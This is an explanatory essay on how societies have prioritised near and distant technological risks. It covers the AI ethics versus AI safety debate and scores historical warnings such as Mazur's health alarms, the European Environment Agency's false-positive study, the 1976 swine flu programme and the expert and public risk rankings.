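# How well societies have prioritised near and distant technological risks

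## Near and distant risks, and how a society's priorities can be scored

A new technology usually brings some harms that people can already count and others that they can only forecast. Governments, researchers and the public have limited money and attention to divide between the two, and scholars of risk have asked how well past societies did so. Here, a near risk is a harm that is already occurring, or that people expect within a few years from technology in use. A distant risk is one that people expect later, or from capabilities that do not yet exist, and so know mainly through arguments or models.

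In 2023 the question became a public dispute over artificial intelligence. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. In June the editors of the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had already called for attention to present problems. Calo (2023) argued in the magazine *Undark* that a society can in theory attend to both kinds of risk, but that in practice "money and attention are finite", and companies find a hypothetical threat much cheaper to discuss than bias, lost jobs or energy use. In *AI Causes Real Harm* (*Scientific American*, 2024), Alex Hanna and Emily Bender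 listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software, and accused corporate labs of misdirecting regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

The people under attack replied that nobody has to choose between near and distant risks. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had been asked to stop talking about catastrophe, answered in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet for the sake of the debate on child labour. Others went further and said that societies habitually neglect the future, so present risks need no extra help getting attention.

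AI ethics researchers concentrate on present harms and AI safety researchers on risks from more capable systems, and the two groups mostly ignore each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score 3,555 papers from the two fields. They classed 95.4% as not engaging with the other field and only 32 papers as openly confronting it.

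### Two causal claims

The distraction hypothesis is that talk of AI catastrophe crowds out concern for the harms AI does now. Crowding out means that a rise in attention or resources for one risk causes a fall for another. Because this is a causal claim, testing it requires comparing the attention and resources that present harms received with what they would have received if nobody had raised the alarm about extinction, rather than only tracking the two trends.

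In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the steps in the hypothesis that talk of existential risk draws effort away from AI's present harms. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.) Critics claim that doom talk feeds hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think that ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. They also argue that even if doom talk did attract investors and give technology executives control of the policy debate, present harms would lose out only if the total effort on AI's problems could not grow.

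The opposite claim is that present harms crowd out preparation for distant ones, because people spend money on damage they can already see. The best-known evidence comes from natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American election returns with government spending and found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, although each $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. The 2035 Initiative disputes this reading of voters in *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. It draws on work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who blame legislators for failing to act on existing public support for preparedness.

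The claim that a society neglects the future is weaker than the claim that spending on present harms crowds out spending on the future, but people often confuse the two. NTI's *Risky Business* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as saying that humanity spends less on securing its long-term potential than on ice cream. That level of spending may well be a scandal, but it doesn't show whether the money went to addressing present harms instead or was never offered.

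The two crowding-out claims look like opposites, yet they rest on the same assumption. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, laid it out with two neighbouring fields, A and B, that draw on a common pool. Write the change in B's share as

ΔB = ΔPool − ΔA.

If the pool is fixed, every unit that A or B gains is a unit the other loses, so both complaints are true at once. If A's growth enlarges the pool, whether B loses depends on how much the pool grows. Suppose safety starts with 40 units and ethics with 60, and safety gains 20. Ethics drops to 50 if the pool grows from 100 to 110, but rises to 70 if the pool grows to 130.

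The last case is complementarity, in which concern about one risk, or work on it, increases concern about another or protection against it. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan proposed that this happens because present and future harms share causes. Engineers cannot yet make AI systems behave reliably as intended, and competition pushes companies to release them anyway. One American health system's software used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, so Black patients got less care than they needed. Brauner and Chan argue that outside auditors who look for that sort of error could also catch a future system that escapes human control. Researchers have since used surveys and experiments to study whether such overlaps outweigh the competition for money.

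### Four questions inside "near" and "distant"

Part of the disagreement comes from the terms "near-term" and "long-term" themselves. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers on AI used them to describe four different things: how soon an impact comes, how advanced a capability it needs, how certain it is, and how extreme it is. Each is a matter of degree. Some writers mixed these within a single definition, using "near-term" for problems society faces today and "long-term" for problems that would arise only with much more advanced AI.

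The same risk can be near in some respects and distant in others. The Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of families of fraud, pushing them into poverty. The technology was in use and the harm was certain, so the risk was near in both respects. But Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustice of this kind, repeated across many systems, could leave inequalities that nobody can later reverse. That impact would arrive decades from now, even though it would come from today's technology.

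In a contrasting example, recounted by Swoboda and colleagues, researchers showed in 2022 that an AI system for designing medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some potentially deadlier than any known. That step required no further advance in AI. But the harm had not happened, its probability was unknown, and the worst case was extreme. The risk is therefore near when sorted by capability but speculative when sorted by certainty.

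Confusing the questions leads people to rebut claims their opponents didn't make. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for worrying about superhuman AI by pointing to a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon.

The labels "near" and "distant" also go out of date. Häggström notes that the most ambitious forecast of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, and that by 2024 many estimates had fallen to less than ten years. He therefore proposed dropping the term "long-term". It seems enough to date the labels instead, since a risk that was distant when people ranked it can be near a few years later. It is fair to judge their ranking by what they could have known at the time.

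### Price's reply to *Nature*

Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the two camps really disagree about how to weigh certain problems against extreme ones. In *Big bang, low bar*, a longer version of his reply with Connelly, Price (2024) proposed a rule for this trade-off, which is that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already work this way. They test many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one heart-attack patient is so much worse than an unnecessary test. Criminal courts, by contrast, require strong proof before they convict, because a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal.

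Price concluded that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to set an extinction risk aside. He thought the editors of *Nature*, who had written of "fearmongering narratives", could not have had the expertise to meet that burden, since leading scientists in the field were among those worried. He suggested commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as an upper limit on acceptable risk.

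One objection is that the rule would forbid almost anything. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle and its crew of seven. For eight billion people, the same expected number of deaths would permit a chance of about 1 in 114 trillion, which is too small for anyone to estimate. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are very far from tiny. That answers the objection for AI, but not for the rule as a general guide to priorities. Wiener (2005), reviewing Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* and Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, pointed out that the lower the probability one is willing to consider, the more catastrophes one can imagine, until ranking them becomes nearly impossible.

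The rule also does not refute the distraction hypothesis. An editor could grant that extinction deserves serious study and still believe that each headline about it takes attention away from the victims of present harms. Price recommends handling both kinds of risk together, partly to use scarce resources better, but this recommendation is not evidence about where attention goes.

### What counts as a priority

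A society's priorities can be inferred from how experts or the public rank risks when asked, how much attention newspapers and politicians give to each risk, how much money governments and donors spend on it, and what laws legislators pass. These measures often indicate different priorities.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) documented such a disagreement internally. In 1986 its head asked 75 of its professionals to compare 31 environmental problems. According to the encyclopedia entry *Comparative Risk*, they reported that the agency's priorities followed public opinion more closely than their own estimates of risk. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, attributed this to statutes that prescribe much of what the agency does, pressure from politicians and the public, bureaucratic habits, and poor data. A statute can also keep funding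 directed at a problem after concern about it has faded.

There is a similar mismatch in AI policy. In 2024, after more than a year of headlines about the risk of human extinction from AI, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

A society's score also depends on whose ranking of risks it uses. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that the public worries more than experts about dangers it has experienced, and less than experts about rare catastrophes. A finding that "society" ignored a distant risk may therefore be true of only one of these groups.

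### A two-by-two score

The scoring scheme combines two judgements, whether people at the time ranked a risk high or low and whether the harm was large or small. The American examples below draw on *Comparing perceptions of risk*, which sets a March 1990 poll beside the priorities of the EPA's science advisers, and on the newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, which summarised the EPA staff's report in 1987.

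| | Harm large | Harm small |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked high | Common air pollutants, 1990: 56% of the public said "very serious", and the EPA's advisers agreed | Hazardous waste sites, 1990: 66% said "very serious", but EPA staff had rated the risk relatively low |
| Ranked low | Global warming, 1987: low public concern, but EPA staff rated the risk relatively high | A particle collider that destroys the Earth: Posner warned of it, physicists kept running colliders, and nothing happened |

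When a society prioritises well, its cases fall in the top-left and bottom-right cells. The bottom-left cell holds missed warnings, which are early, correct warnings that nobody acted on in time. Cases in the top-right cell are false alarms if later evidence showed that the hazard was absent or negligible.

The score depends on the date and on the measure. By March 1990, 48% of Americans called climate change very serious, so it had moved some way up the table in three years. A risk can also rank high on attention and low on money, in which case it needs a separate score for each. Nobody has fully counted the harm from waste sites, so their score relies on the experts' estimate, which could be wrong.

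### Why the harm column is hard to fill in

The waste sites raise the problem of the prevention paradox, which here means that a successfully prevented risk looks afterwards as if it never existed. (Epidemiologists use the phrase for something else.) The EPA's staff recognised that some problems might be low-risk because of the agency's attention. If so, waste sites belong one cell to the left, and cutting the budget because the harm is small would bring the harm back. People still have the same argument about whether repairs averted the year 2000 computer problem. The best available check is to see what happened in places or periods where nobody took the precaution.

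Luck is a separate problem, because we see only one of the outcomes that could have happened. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and another puts it at zero. Even if the first is right, there is a 90% chance that nothing happens, so a quiet outcome is only weak evidence for the second. A person who began by giving the two equal credence should still give the first about 47% afterwards (0.45 divided by 0.95). Pooling cases helps, but slowly. With ten independent risks of 10% each, there is a 35% chance that none materialises, and it takes 29 such risks for that chance to fall below 5%.

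We learn far more about a risk from a disaster than from a quiet year. NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The first 24 flights came back safely, but there was a 79% chance of that even if the engineers were right, so the clean record was almost no evidence for the managers' figure. *Challenger* broke apart on the 25th flight, which made the full record nearly 800 times as likely under the engineers' figure as under the managers'.

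A warning should be scored as a false alarm only if someone shows that the hazard was missing or negligible, not merely because no disaster followed. If the hazard was real but caused no disaster, the better test, set out in Wiener's review, is whether the probability of the loss multiplied by its size justified the cost of prevention, given the evidence people had beforehand. Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure. On that figure, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be worth up to $600 million, whether or not extinction would ever have happened.

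The choice of cases can also distort the score. Wiener complained that *Collapse* mainly sampled societies that failed, which made it impossible to test what separates failure from success. Collections of warnings have the same weakness. Twenty warnings chosen because they came true have a hit rate of 100% by construction, so they don't show how often warnings of that kind come true. Collecting only famous false alarms produces the opposite error, and even a fair count of them would not prove that the alarm system was bad. As Diamond argues, a system sensitive enough to catch real dangers will also produce some false alarms. The selection problem is worst in the bottom-right cell, because people seldom write the history of a danger that they ignored and that never came. The collider is available as an example largely because Posner discussed it in a book.

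## Past warnings scored with hindsight

A few researchers have taken lists of old warnings and checked each one against what scientists learned later. This is better evidence than a handful of famous cases, but much of the disagreement between their results comes from how they compiled the lists.

### Mazur's 31 alarms

In 1977 Edward Lawless published a book of case histories of technologies that had alarmed the public. His team started with more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news reports about a technology worried people, and chose 45 to study in detail. They meant the 45 to be representative but followed no strict rule in choosing them. They left out routine transport accidents, industrial fires, dangerous workplaces and almost everything involving government security.

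Allan Mazur, an engineer and sociologist at Syracuse University, returned to this collection in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004). He took 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971, including ones about fluoridated water, DDT, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills, and asked whether each had proved true after some 30 more years of research. He relied on scientific consensus, which he thinks eventually forms around most alleged hazards, and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not.

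Of the 31 scares, 58% were valid. They were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the margin of error would run from about 41% to 74%. Still, believing every one of these scares would have been wrong about four times in ten, which is less often than dismissing them all.

Mazur then looked for features that people could have used at the time to judge whether a warning was true. The best guide was the warning's source. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates, so officials and advocates must have been right less than half the time. Warnings that appeared in isolation also proved true more often than those that appeared when the news was already full of health scares. According to a review of the book in *Resources* magazine, warnings that journalists or their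 sources had hyped were as likely to be valid as those that got routine treatment, so the amount of coverage would not have helped anyone decide which of these hazards deserved money.

The warning about DDT is an exception to both of Mazur's rules. Rachel Carson had some scientific training, but she wrote *Silent Spring* as a journalist and a citizen, not as a researcher at an institution. Her readers remembered two recent scares, a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide.

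The rules may also fit Mazur's list better than they would fit a new one, because he found them in the same 31 cases that he had scored. The finding about sources is somewhat circular, because researchers at recognised institutions, who issued the more reliable warnings, also largely formed the consensus by which Mazur judged all the warnings.

A larger gap is that Lawless's team considered only alarms that had made the news, so the list omits any correct warning that was never reported. A reviewer of Mazur in the journal *Choice* noted that no comparable study existed of warnings that were neither hyped nor heeded but later proved true. The 18 valid alarms are therefore evidence of the quality of public alarms, but they reveal very little about how many real dangers the public never heard of.

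### Eighty-eight alleged over-reactions

The European Environment Agency, which supplies the European Union with environmental information, started from the missed warnings instead. In *Late lessons from early warnings*, Harremoës, Gee and colleagues (2001) collected 14 histories of hazards such as asbestos, X-rays and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They asked contributors to find the first credible warning of each hazard and trace what governments did about it. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency told contributors to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times" rather than with hindsight.

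All 14 cases were missed warnings. The editors used them to argue for the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities should sometimes act against a plausible hazard before they have proof. Critics reply that the principle leads governments to regulate trivial or imaginary dangers. The agency therefore included a study of such false alarms in a second volume in 2013.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases of claimed over-regulation by searching the literature and interviewing people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Many of the cases came from a few books by critics of regulation. Lieberman and Kwon's 1998 collection of "unfounded health scares" is a source for 28 of them.

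They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if a government had acted against the suspected risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They took the phrase from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which used it for confidence of 67% to 95%. For evidence, they looked first for reviews by international bodies, then for reviews by national ones, and used individual journal papers only when they found neither.

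Four of the 88 cases passed. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had already published the same count in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The full list breaks down as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
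| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The acid rain case shows how little damage could be enough for a risk to count as "real". Critics had written that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or health. A 1996 federal assessment found no known damage in most forests, but it did find damage in some highly sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir. Hansen and Tickner therefore scored the risk as real. The finding refutes the critics' claim, but it doesn't settle whether the controls were worth their cost.

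Nitrites are a more encouraging example. They protect cured meat against botulism, but in the body they can form chemicals that cause cancer. American regulators considered a ban in the late 1970s but rejected it. In 1978 they told bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within about 20 years the typical nitrite residue in cured meat had fallen to a fifth of its former level. The episode looks more like a regulator handling two real risks at once than the baseless scare critics called it.

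### The swine flu programme of 1976

The costliest of the four false positives began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a respiratory infection and one died after a forced march. The cause was a new strain of influenza that resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people.

Several theories of the time made a disaster the following winter seem plausible. New strains typically appeared at a low level late in one flu season and returned as an epidemic in the next. Some researchers thought that major epidemics came about every eleven years, so after those of 1946, 1957 and 1968, another seemed plausible in the late 1970s. Others thought that virulent strains came back after 60 or 70 years. A major epidemic had also followed every previous new strain.

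In March President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, saying he would rather "gamble on the side of caution". One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Officials rejected this because distribution would take too long. In 1957 they had given only about a quarter of the doses before large outbreaks began. There was also evidence that the new virus was mild. When British researchers injected six volunteers with it, four developed minor symptoms and two had none.

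About 40 million of 200 million Americans got the vaccine. By mid-December the authorities had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, six of them fatal. Between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 vaccinated people had developed it, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The government suspended the programme, and swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter.

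The federal government had spent over $100 million, and state and local agencies about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, which cost roughly another $100 million in compensation and legal expenses. Hansen and Tickner add that the programme diverted resources from other potentially serious health risks. That would be crowding out, but they don't say which risks lost money or how much.

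It is less clear that the decision was a mistake. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented half of the financial loss from a pandemic of that size, the programme was worth its expected price of $135 million as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. At the final price of about $225 million, the threshold was about 12%. Counting the lives it might have saved would lower both thresholds. Hansen and Tickner also do not think the decision was obviously wrong, even in hindsight, given the science and the stakes.

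The case also does not clearly fit their own definition. The pandemic's failure to arrive does not show that it was impossible, although the volunteer study does suggest that the virus was less dangerous than officials feared. The same doubt applies to southern corn leaf blight, a fungus that destroyed much of the American corn harvest in 1970. The Department of Agriculture arranged extra planting in 1971 because it expected the blight to return. The hazard was real and the blight did return, but the government was lucky that it did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

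Only the other two cases clearly involve a hazard that didn't exist. American regulators required a cancer warning on saccharin after it caused bladder tumours in rats, by a mechanism that scientists now generally consider irrelevant to humans. They also delayed approval of food irradiation, which kills bacteria, and international reviews have since found irradiated food safe to eat. Under the stricter test for false alarms, the count may be closer to two than to four.

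### Why 13 of 31 and 4 of 88 do not conflict

Mazur found that 42% of alarms were false, and Hansen and Tickner found that 5% of alleged over-reactions were regulatory false positives. These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, and neither is the rate at which societies worry about nothing.

Mazur started with publicised alarms, both true and false, and asked whether each alarm was correct, regardless of whether a government had acted. Hansen and Tickner started with cases that critics had already called over-reactions, and asked whether a government had regulated a hazard that did not exist. Their 5% is closer to a measure of how often the critics were right than of how often regulators were wrong. Finding out how often regulators act on false alarms would require starting from a list of precautionary regulations, including all those that nobody complained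 about.

Seven cases that Hansen and Tickner took from Mazur show how much the verdict on a warning depends on the scoring rule. None met their definition of a regulatory false positive. Two, Chemical Mace and laundry detergents, were excluded because no government had regulated them. Three more were classed as trade-offs, narrowly defined risks or unsettled evidence. The cranberry scare, which the *Resources* review calls false, was classed as unsettled. Hansen and Tickner fully reversed the verdict only on mercury in fish and monosodium glutamate, which they scored as real risks.

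The treatment of undecided cases matters even more. Mazur sorted every alarm into valid or not valid, while Hansen and Tickner left 32 of theirs open. If all 32 proved harmless and governments had regulated all of them, the count would rise from 4 to 36 of 88, or 41%. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows how much the low figure depends on leaving those cases open.

The Scientific Alliance, a British advocacy group, objected in an article on the Cambridge Network site that campaigners' scares are left out of the count of false alarms when governments decline to act on them. The MMR scare is the obvious example, though the group wrongly said that Hansen and Tickner had left it undecided. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the scare was not a regulatory error, but some British parents stopped having their children vaccinated. Any estimate of the harm false alarms do to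 a society has to include those missed vaccinations.

### Is the fear of false positives misplaced?

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion.

The comparison between missed warnings and false positives is the weakest part of the argument. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) acknowledges that most of the cases in its two volumes are missed warnings. Its editors looked for histories with lessons about late action, and chose topics with the help of advisers, including members of an academy that studies environmental and occupational disease. Cases chosen this way can't show that missed warnings outnumber false positives.

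The agency looked for counterexamples by inviting industry representatives to submit cases of unnecessary precaution for the first volume, but no suitable ones emerged. This is some evidence that such cases were rare, since industry had every reason to supply them. But the standards of proof differed for the two kinds of error. A false positive required high confidence that the hazard was absent, while a missed warning could be included on the judgement of the editors and their advisers. The 2013 volume lists bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, among its missed warnings, although Hansen and Tickner mention scientists who consider its regulation excessive. The 2001 volume treats mad cow disease as a failure of precaution, but Hansen and Tickner score it as undecided.

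Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that Hansen and his co-authors had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He said they sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as a measured value, and sometimes treated a reported statistical association as proof of cause. Such a method could classify a non-existent risk as real, so it might fail to find false positives even if there were many. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but say they are confident in the overall result.

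Critics of precaution object both to regulating risks that don't exist and to over-regulating minor ones. Even if every label is right, the study tests only for the first. A rule that costs a billion dollars and prevents one death would not count as a false positive, because the risk it addresses is real.

Hansen and Tickner also suggest that they found so few false positives because agencies already try hard to avoid them, agency procedures are slow, and industry can challenge agencies in court. If so, four mistakes is roughly what one would expect from regulators who seldom act on thin evidence. We can infer little from it about how many mistakes they would make if they acted earlier, as Hansen and Tickner want.

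The critics' lists of supposed hoaxes and scares included the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, ozone depletion, and PCBs (a group of toxic industrial chemicals). Even if Cox is right about many of the 28 "real" cases, such lists are poor evidence that governments often regulate imaginary dangers.

### Fifteen issues named in advance

Mazur, Lawless and the European researchers all assembled their lists after the events. In a horizon scan, a panel instead names emerging issues on a fixed date, so that anyone can check later how they developed. In 2009 a group of conservation researchers picked 15 then poorly known issues that might have large effects on biodiversity.

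Ten years later, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, traced each issue through the scientific literature and the news. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread prominence and effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged.

Eleven of the 15 issues became at least moderately important, which is a good record for a list meant to find things that few people had heard of. But Sutherland and colleagues judged how far each topic had developed, and a topic can develop without causing harm, so the figure doesn't show how often warnings of harm came true. One of the five most prominent issues, the use of mobile sensors in environmental work, is at least partly an opportunity. There is also no comparison group. Checking the issues that the panel considered and rejected would show whether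 it had chosen better than chance.

By the review's rough measure of response, twelve conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the issues, and more involved in them, since 2009. The scan may have contributed, or the organisations may have followed the same news as everyone else.

### A search for action decades ahead

*Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for people who had worked on a severe problem a decade or more before it was expected. The group wanted to know whether anyone had succeeded under the conditions that seem to face people preparing for advanced AI: a new kind of threat, a complicated prediction, little support from other scientists and few chances to learn from mistakes.

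The group gathered 20 leads by searching the internet, asking colleagues and offering a bounty. One researcher, Rick Korzekwa, then spent about half an hour on each and scored it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. The final score was a weighted average. Out of a total weight of 44, the number of years in advance counted for 20, lack of feedback for 10, complexity of the prediction for 5, novelty of the threat for 3, and severity, specificity of the solution and lack of concern among scientists for 2 each.

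For comparison, he scored two cases that researchers had already studied in depth. Leo Szilard, the physicist who tried to keep nuclear research secret before anyone had built a bomb, scored 7.24, and the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering scored 5.70. The highest of the new cases was Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about penicillin resistance, which scored 7.11, just below Szilard. The average was 5.6. One lead had too little information to score.

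These scores aren't very reliable. The high estimate for a typical case was 80% above the low estimate, and more than half of the cases had high estimates above Szilard's score. Changing a single date could also change a score substantially. Ten years of notice earned 7.1 points on the notice criterion and no notice earned 2.75, so losing a decade lowered a case's overall score by (7.1 − 2.75) × 20/44, or about 2 points, which is more than the gap between Szilard and Asilomar. Doctors had found penicillin-resistant bacteria in patients before Fleming gave his warning, but his score relied on a claim that the warning came more than 20 years before the first documented resistance. With no years of notice, his score would drop to about 4, close to that of the preparations for Hurricane Katrina.

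The survey also did not measure success. Korzekwa noted whether the outcome of each effort was known, but a failed effort could score as highly as a successful one. The survey is therefore not evidence that early action fails. It found no clear match for Szilard, but the search took only 10 to 20 hours, so this is weak evidence that such action is rare.

The more useful finding is that even people preparing for rare events usually had feedback to learn from. Planners in New Orleans had earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss, who fortified the Alps against invasion, could watch other countries' wars. AI Impacts suggested that either feedback is common and people preparing for advanced AI will get some too, or AI is unusual in offering so little. Nineteen half-hour reviews are not enough to tell which is right, but the examples do show one way in which attention to present harms can help with later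 ones, since people can learn from a small recent disaster how to prepare for a large one.

### The same cases sorted by delay

None of these researchers sorted their cases into near and distant risks. The sources give enough dates to do it roughly.

| When people expected the harm | Cases | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Technology in use, people already exposed | Most of Mazur's 31 and of Hansen and Tickner's 88 | A mixture: Mazur judged 18 valid and 13 not |
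| Within about a year | Corn blight, 1971; swine flu, 1976 | The blight returned but did less damage; the flu did not return |
| Within about ten years | *The Population Bomb*; the 15 issues of 2009 | The book's predictions proved inaccurate; 11 of the 15 issues had at least moderate effects |
| Over several decades | Ozone loss; global warming | Both real |
| In any year, but with low probability | A nuclear accident like Fukushima; a hurricane like Katrina | Both happened |

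Nearly all the evidence is in the top row. *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (Resources for the Future, 2004) lists thalidomide, asbestos, mercury and X-rays among Mazur's cases, and people were already exposed to all four. His 58% therefore applies to near risks. The rows for longer delays hold only a few cases each, which were listed because they were famous or disputed, so we can't estimate from them how often distant warnings come true.

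The bottom row fits neither label. A flood or a reactor accident could happen tomorrow, yet a reasonable person might not expect it for decades. AI Impacts had trouble with such cases because it is unclear how many years "in advance" anybody is acting.

Sorting by the date of the warning also hides how long the harm can take to appear. Doctors reported the first radiation injuries in 1896, and the first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898. Both concerned exposures already under way. But Harremoës and colleagues expected many thousands of Europeans to die of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, in the 50 years after 2001. Much of the damage from a near risk was still far in the future when the warning came, and acting on the early evidence would have prevented it. Harremoës and colleagues also point out that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and easy to see, while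 the harm from inaction comes later and falls on people who are harder to identify. This supports the view that societies neglect the future, but not the stronger claim that they do so because present harms take up their attention.

Long delays also make warnings harder to score. Most reviews of mobile phones found no sign of harm from less than ten years of use, but chronic diseases can take longer than that to appear, so Hansen and Tickner left the question open. They would have had to do the same for almost any hazard whose effects take decades to show, whether the original warning was good or bad.

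## Risk rankings by the public, experts and global surveys

Mazur and the European researchers judged old warnings one at a time. Ranking hazards is harder, because people can't move one up without moving another down. Three past rankings can be compared with the harm that followed. In the late 1970s the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked laypeople and experts to rate the risks of 30 activities and technologies, and described the results in *Rating the Risks*. The EPA's staff ranked 31 environmental problems in *Unfinished Business* (1987). The World Economic Forum asks its network to rate global risks every year, and published *The Global Risks Report 2020* just as COVID-19 was starting to spread.

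The table shows some of the ranks beside current estimates of harm. The public's ranks for environmental problems come from Roper polls of 1984–86. In the *EPA Journal*'s *Environmental Risk* (1987), Frederick Allen, a member of the EPA's task force, compared them with the staff's ranking. The harm figures vary in quality. Officials count individual road deaths, whereas the figures for radon, air pollution and medical scans come from models. The radon figure is an EPA estimate quoted in *Discover*'s *What You Don't Know Can Kill You*.

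| Hazard and date of ranking | Rank then | Harm, on current estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, late 1970s | League of Women Voters 1st of 30, experts 20th | No confirmed radiation deaths among the American public from reactor accidents. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months, and forecasts of its later cancer deaths run from about 4,000 to tens of thousands |
| X-rays, late 1970s | League 22nd, experts 7th | Models project tens of thousands of future US cancers, or more, from each year's CT scans |
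| Motor vehicles, late 1970s | League 2nd, experts 1st | 30,000 to 40,000 US deaths a year |
| Radon in homes, 1987 | EPA staff joint 1st for cancer; public put indoor air pollution 10th of 15 | About 21,000 US deaths a year |
| Common outdoor air pollutants, 1987 | Staff 22nd for cancer but high or medium overall; public put outdoor air pollution 4th | Roughly 50,000 to 200,000 US deaths a year from fine particles |
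| Abandoned hazardous waste sites, 1987 | Staff 8th for cancer, medium or low overall; public put chemical waste 1st | No full count |
| Global warming, 1987 | Staff high for ecological and welfare damage; public 15th of 15 | Deadlier heatwaves and other damage already, most of the harm still to come, no agreed total |
| Infectious diseases, January 2020 | 10th by impact, outside the top ten by likelihood | Over 7 million recorded deaths from COVID-19, and probably at least twice that in reality |

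### Why laypeople put nuclear power first

Slovic and his colleagues recruited members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), college students, members of a business people's service club and 15 professional risk assessors. Each person ranked the 30 items by risk, gave the least risky one a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky as the lowest-ranked item.

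The researchers found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' scores followed these estimates so closely that the researchers thought the experts took "risk" to mean annual deaths. Laypeople's scores followed the estimates only moderately. The League's members disagreed with the experts most about nuclear power.

The League's members and the students gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in a normal year of anything on the list. When asked how much worse a disastrous year would be, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, the main technical assessment of the time, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. It put the odds against such an accident at about two million to one in any year with 100 reactors running.

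So a lay ranking may reflect how bad a hazard could get rather than how many deaths to expect. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people every year and another has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. Both kill an average of 100 people a year, so an expert who ranks by average annual deaths would rank them equally. Someone who particularly fears catastrophes would rank the rare disaster first, even if they had all the numbers right.

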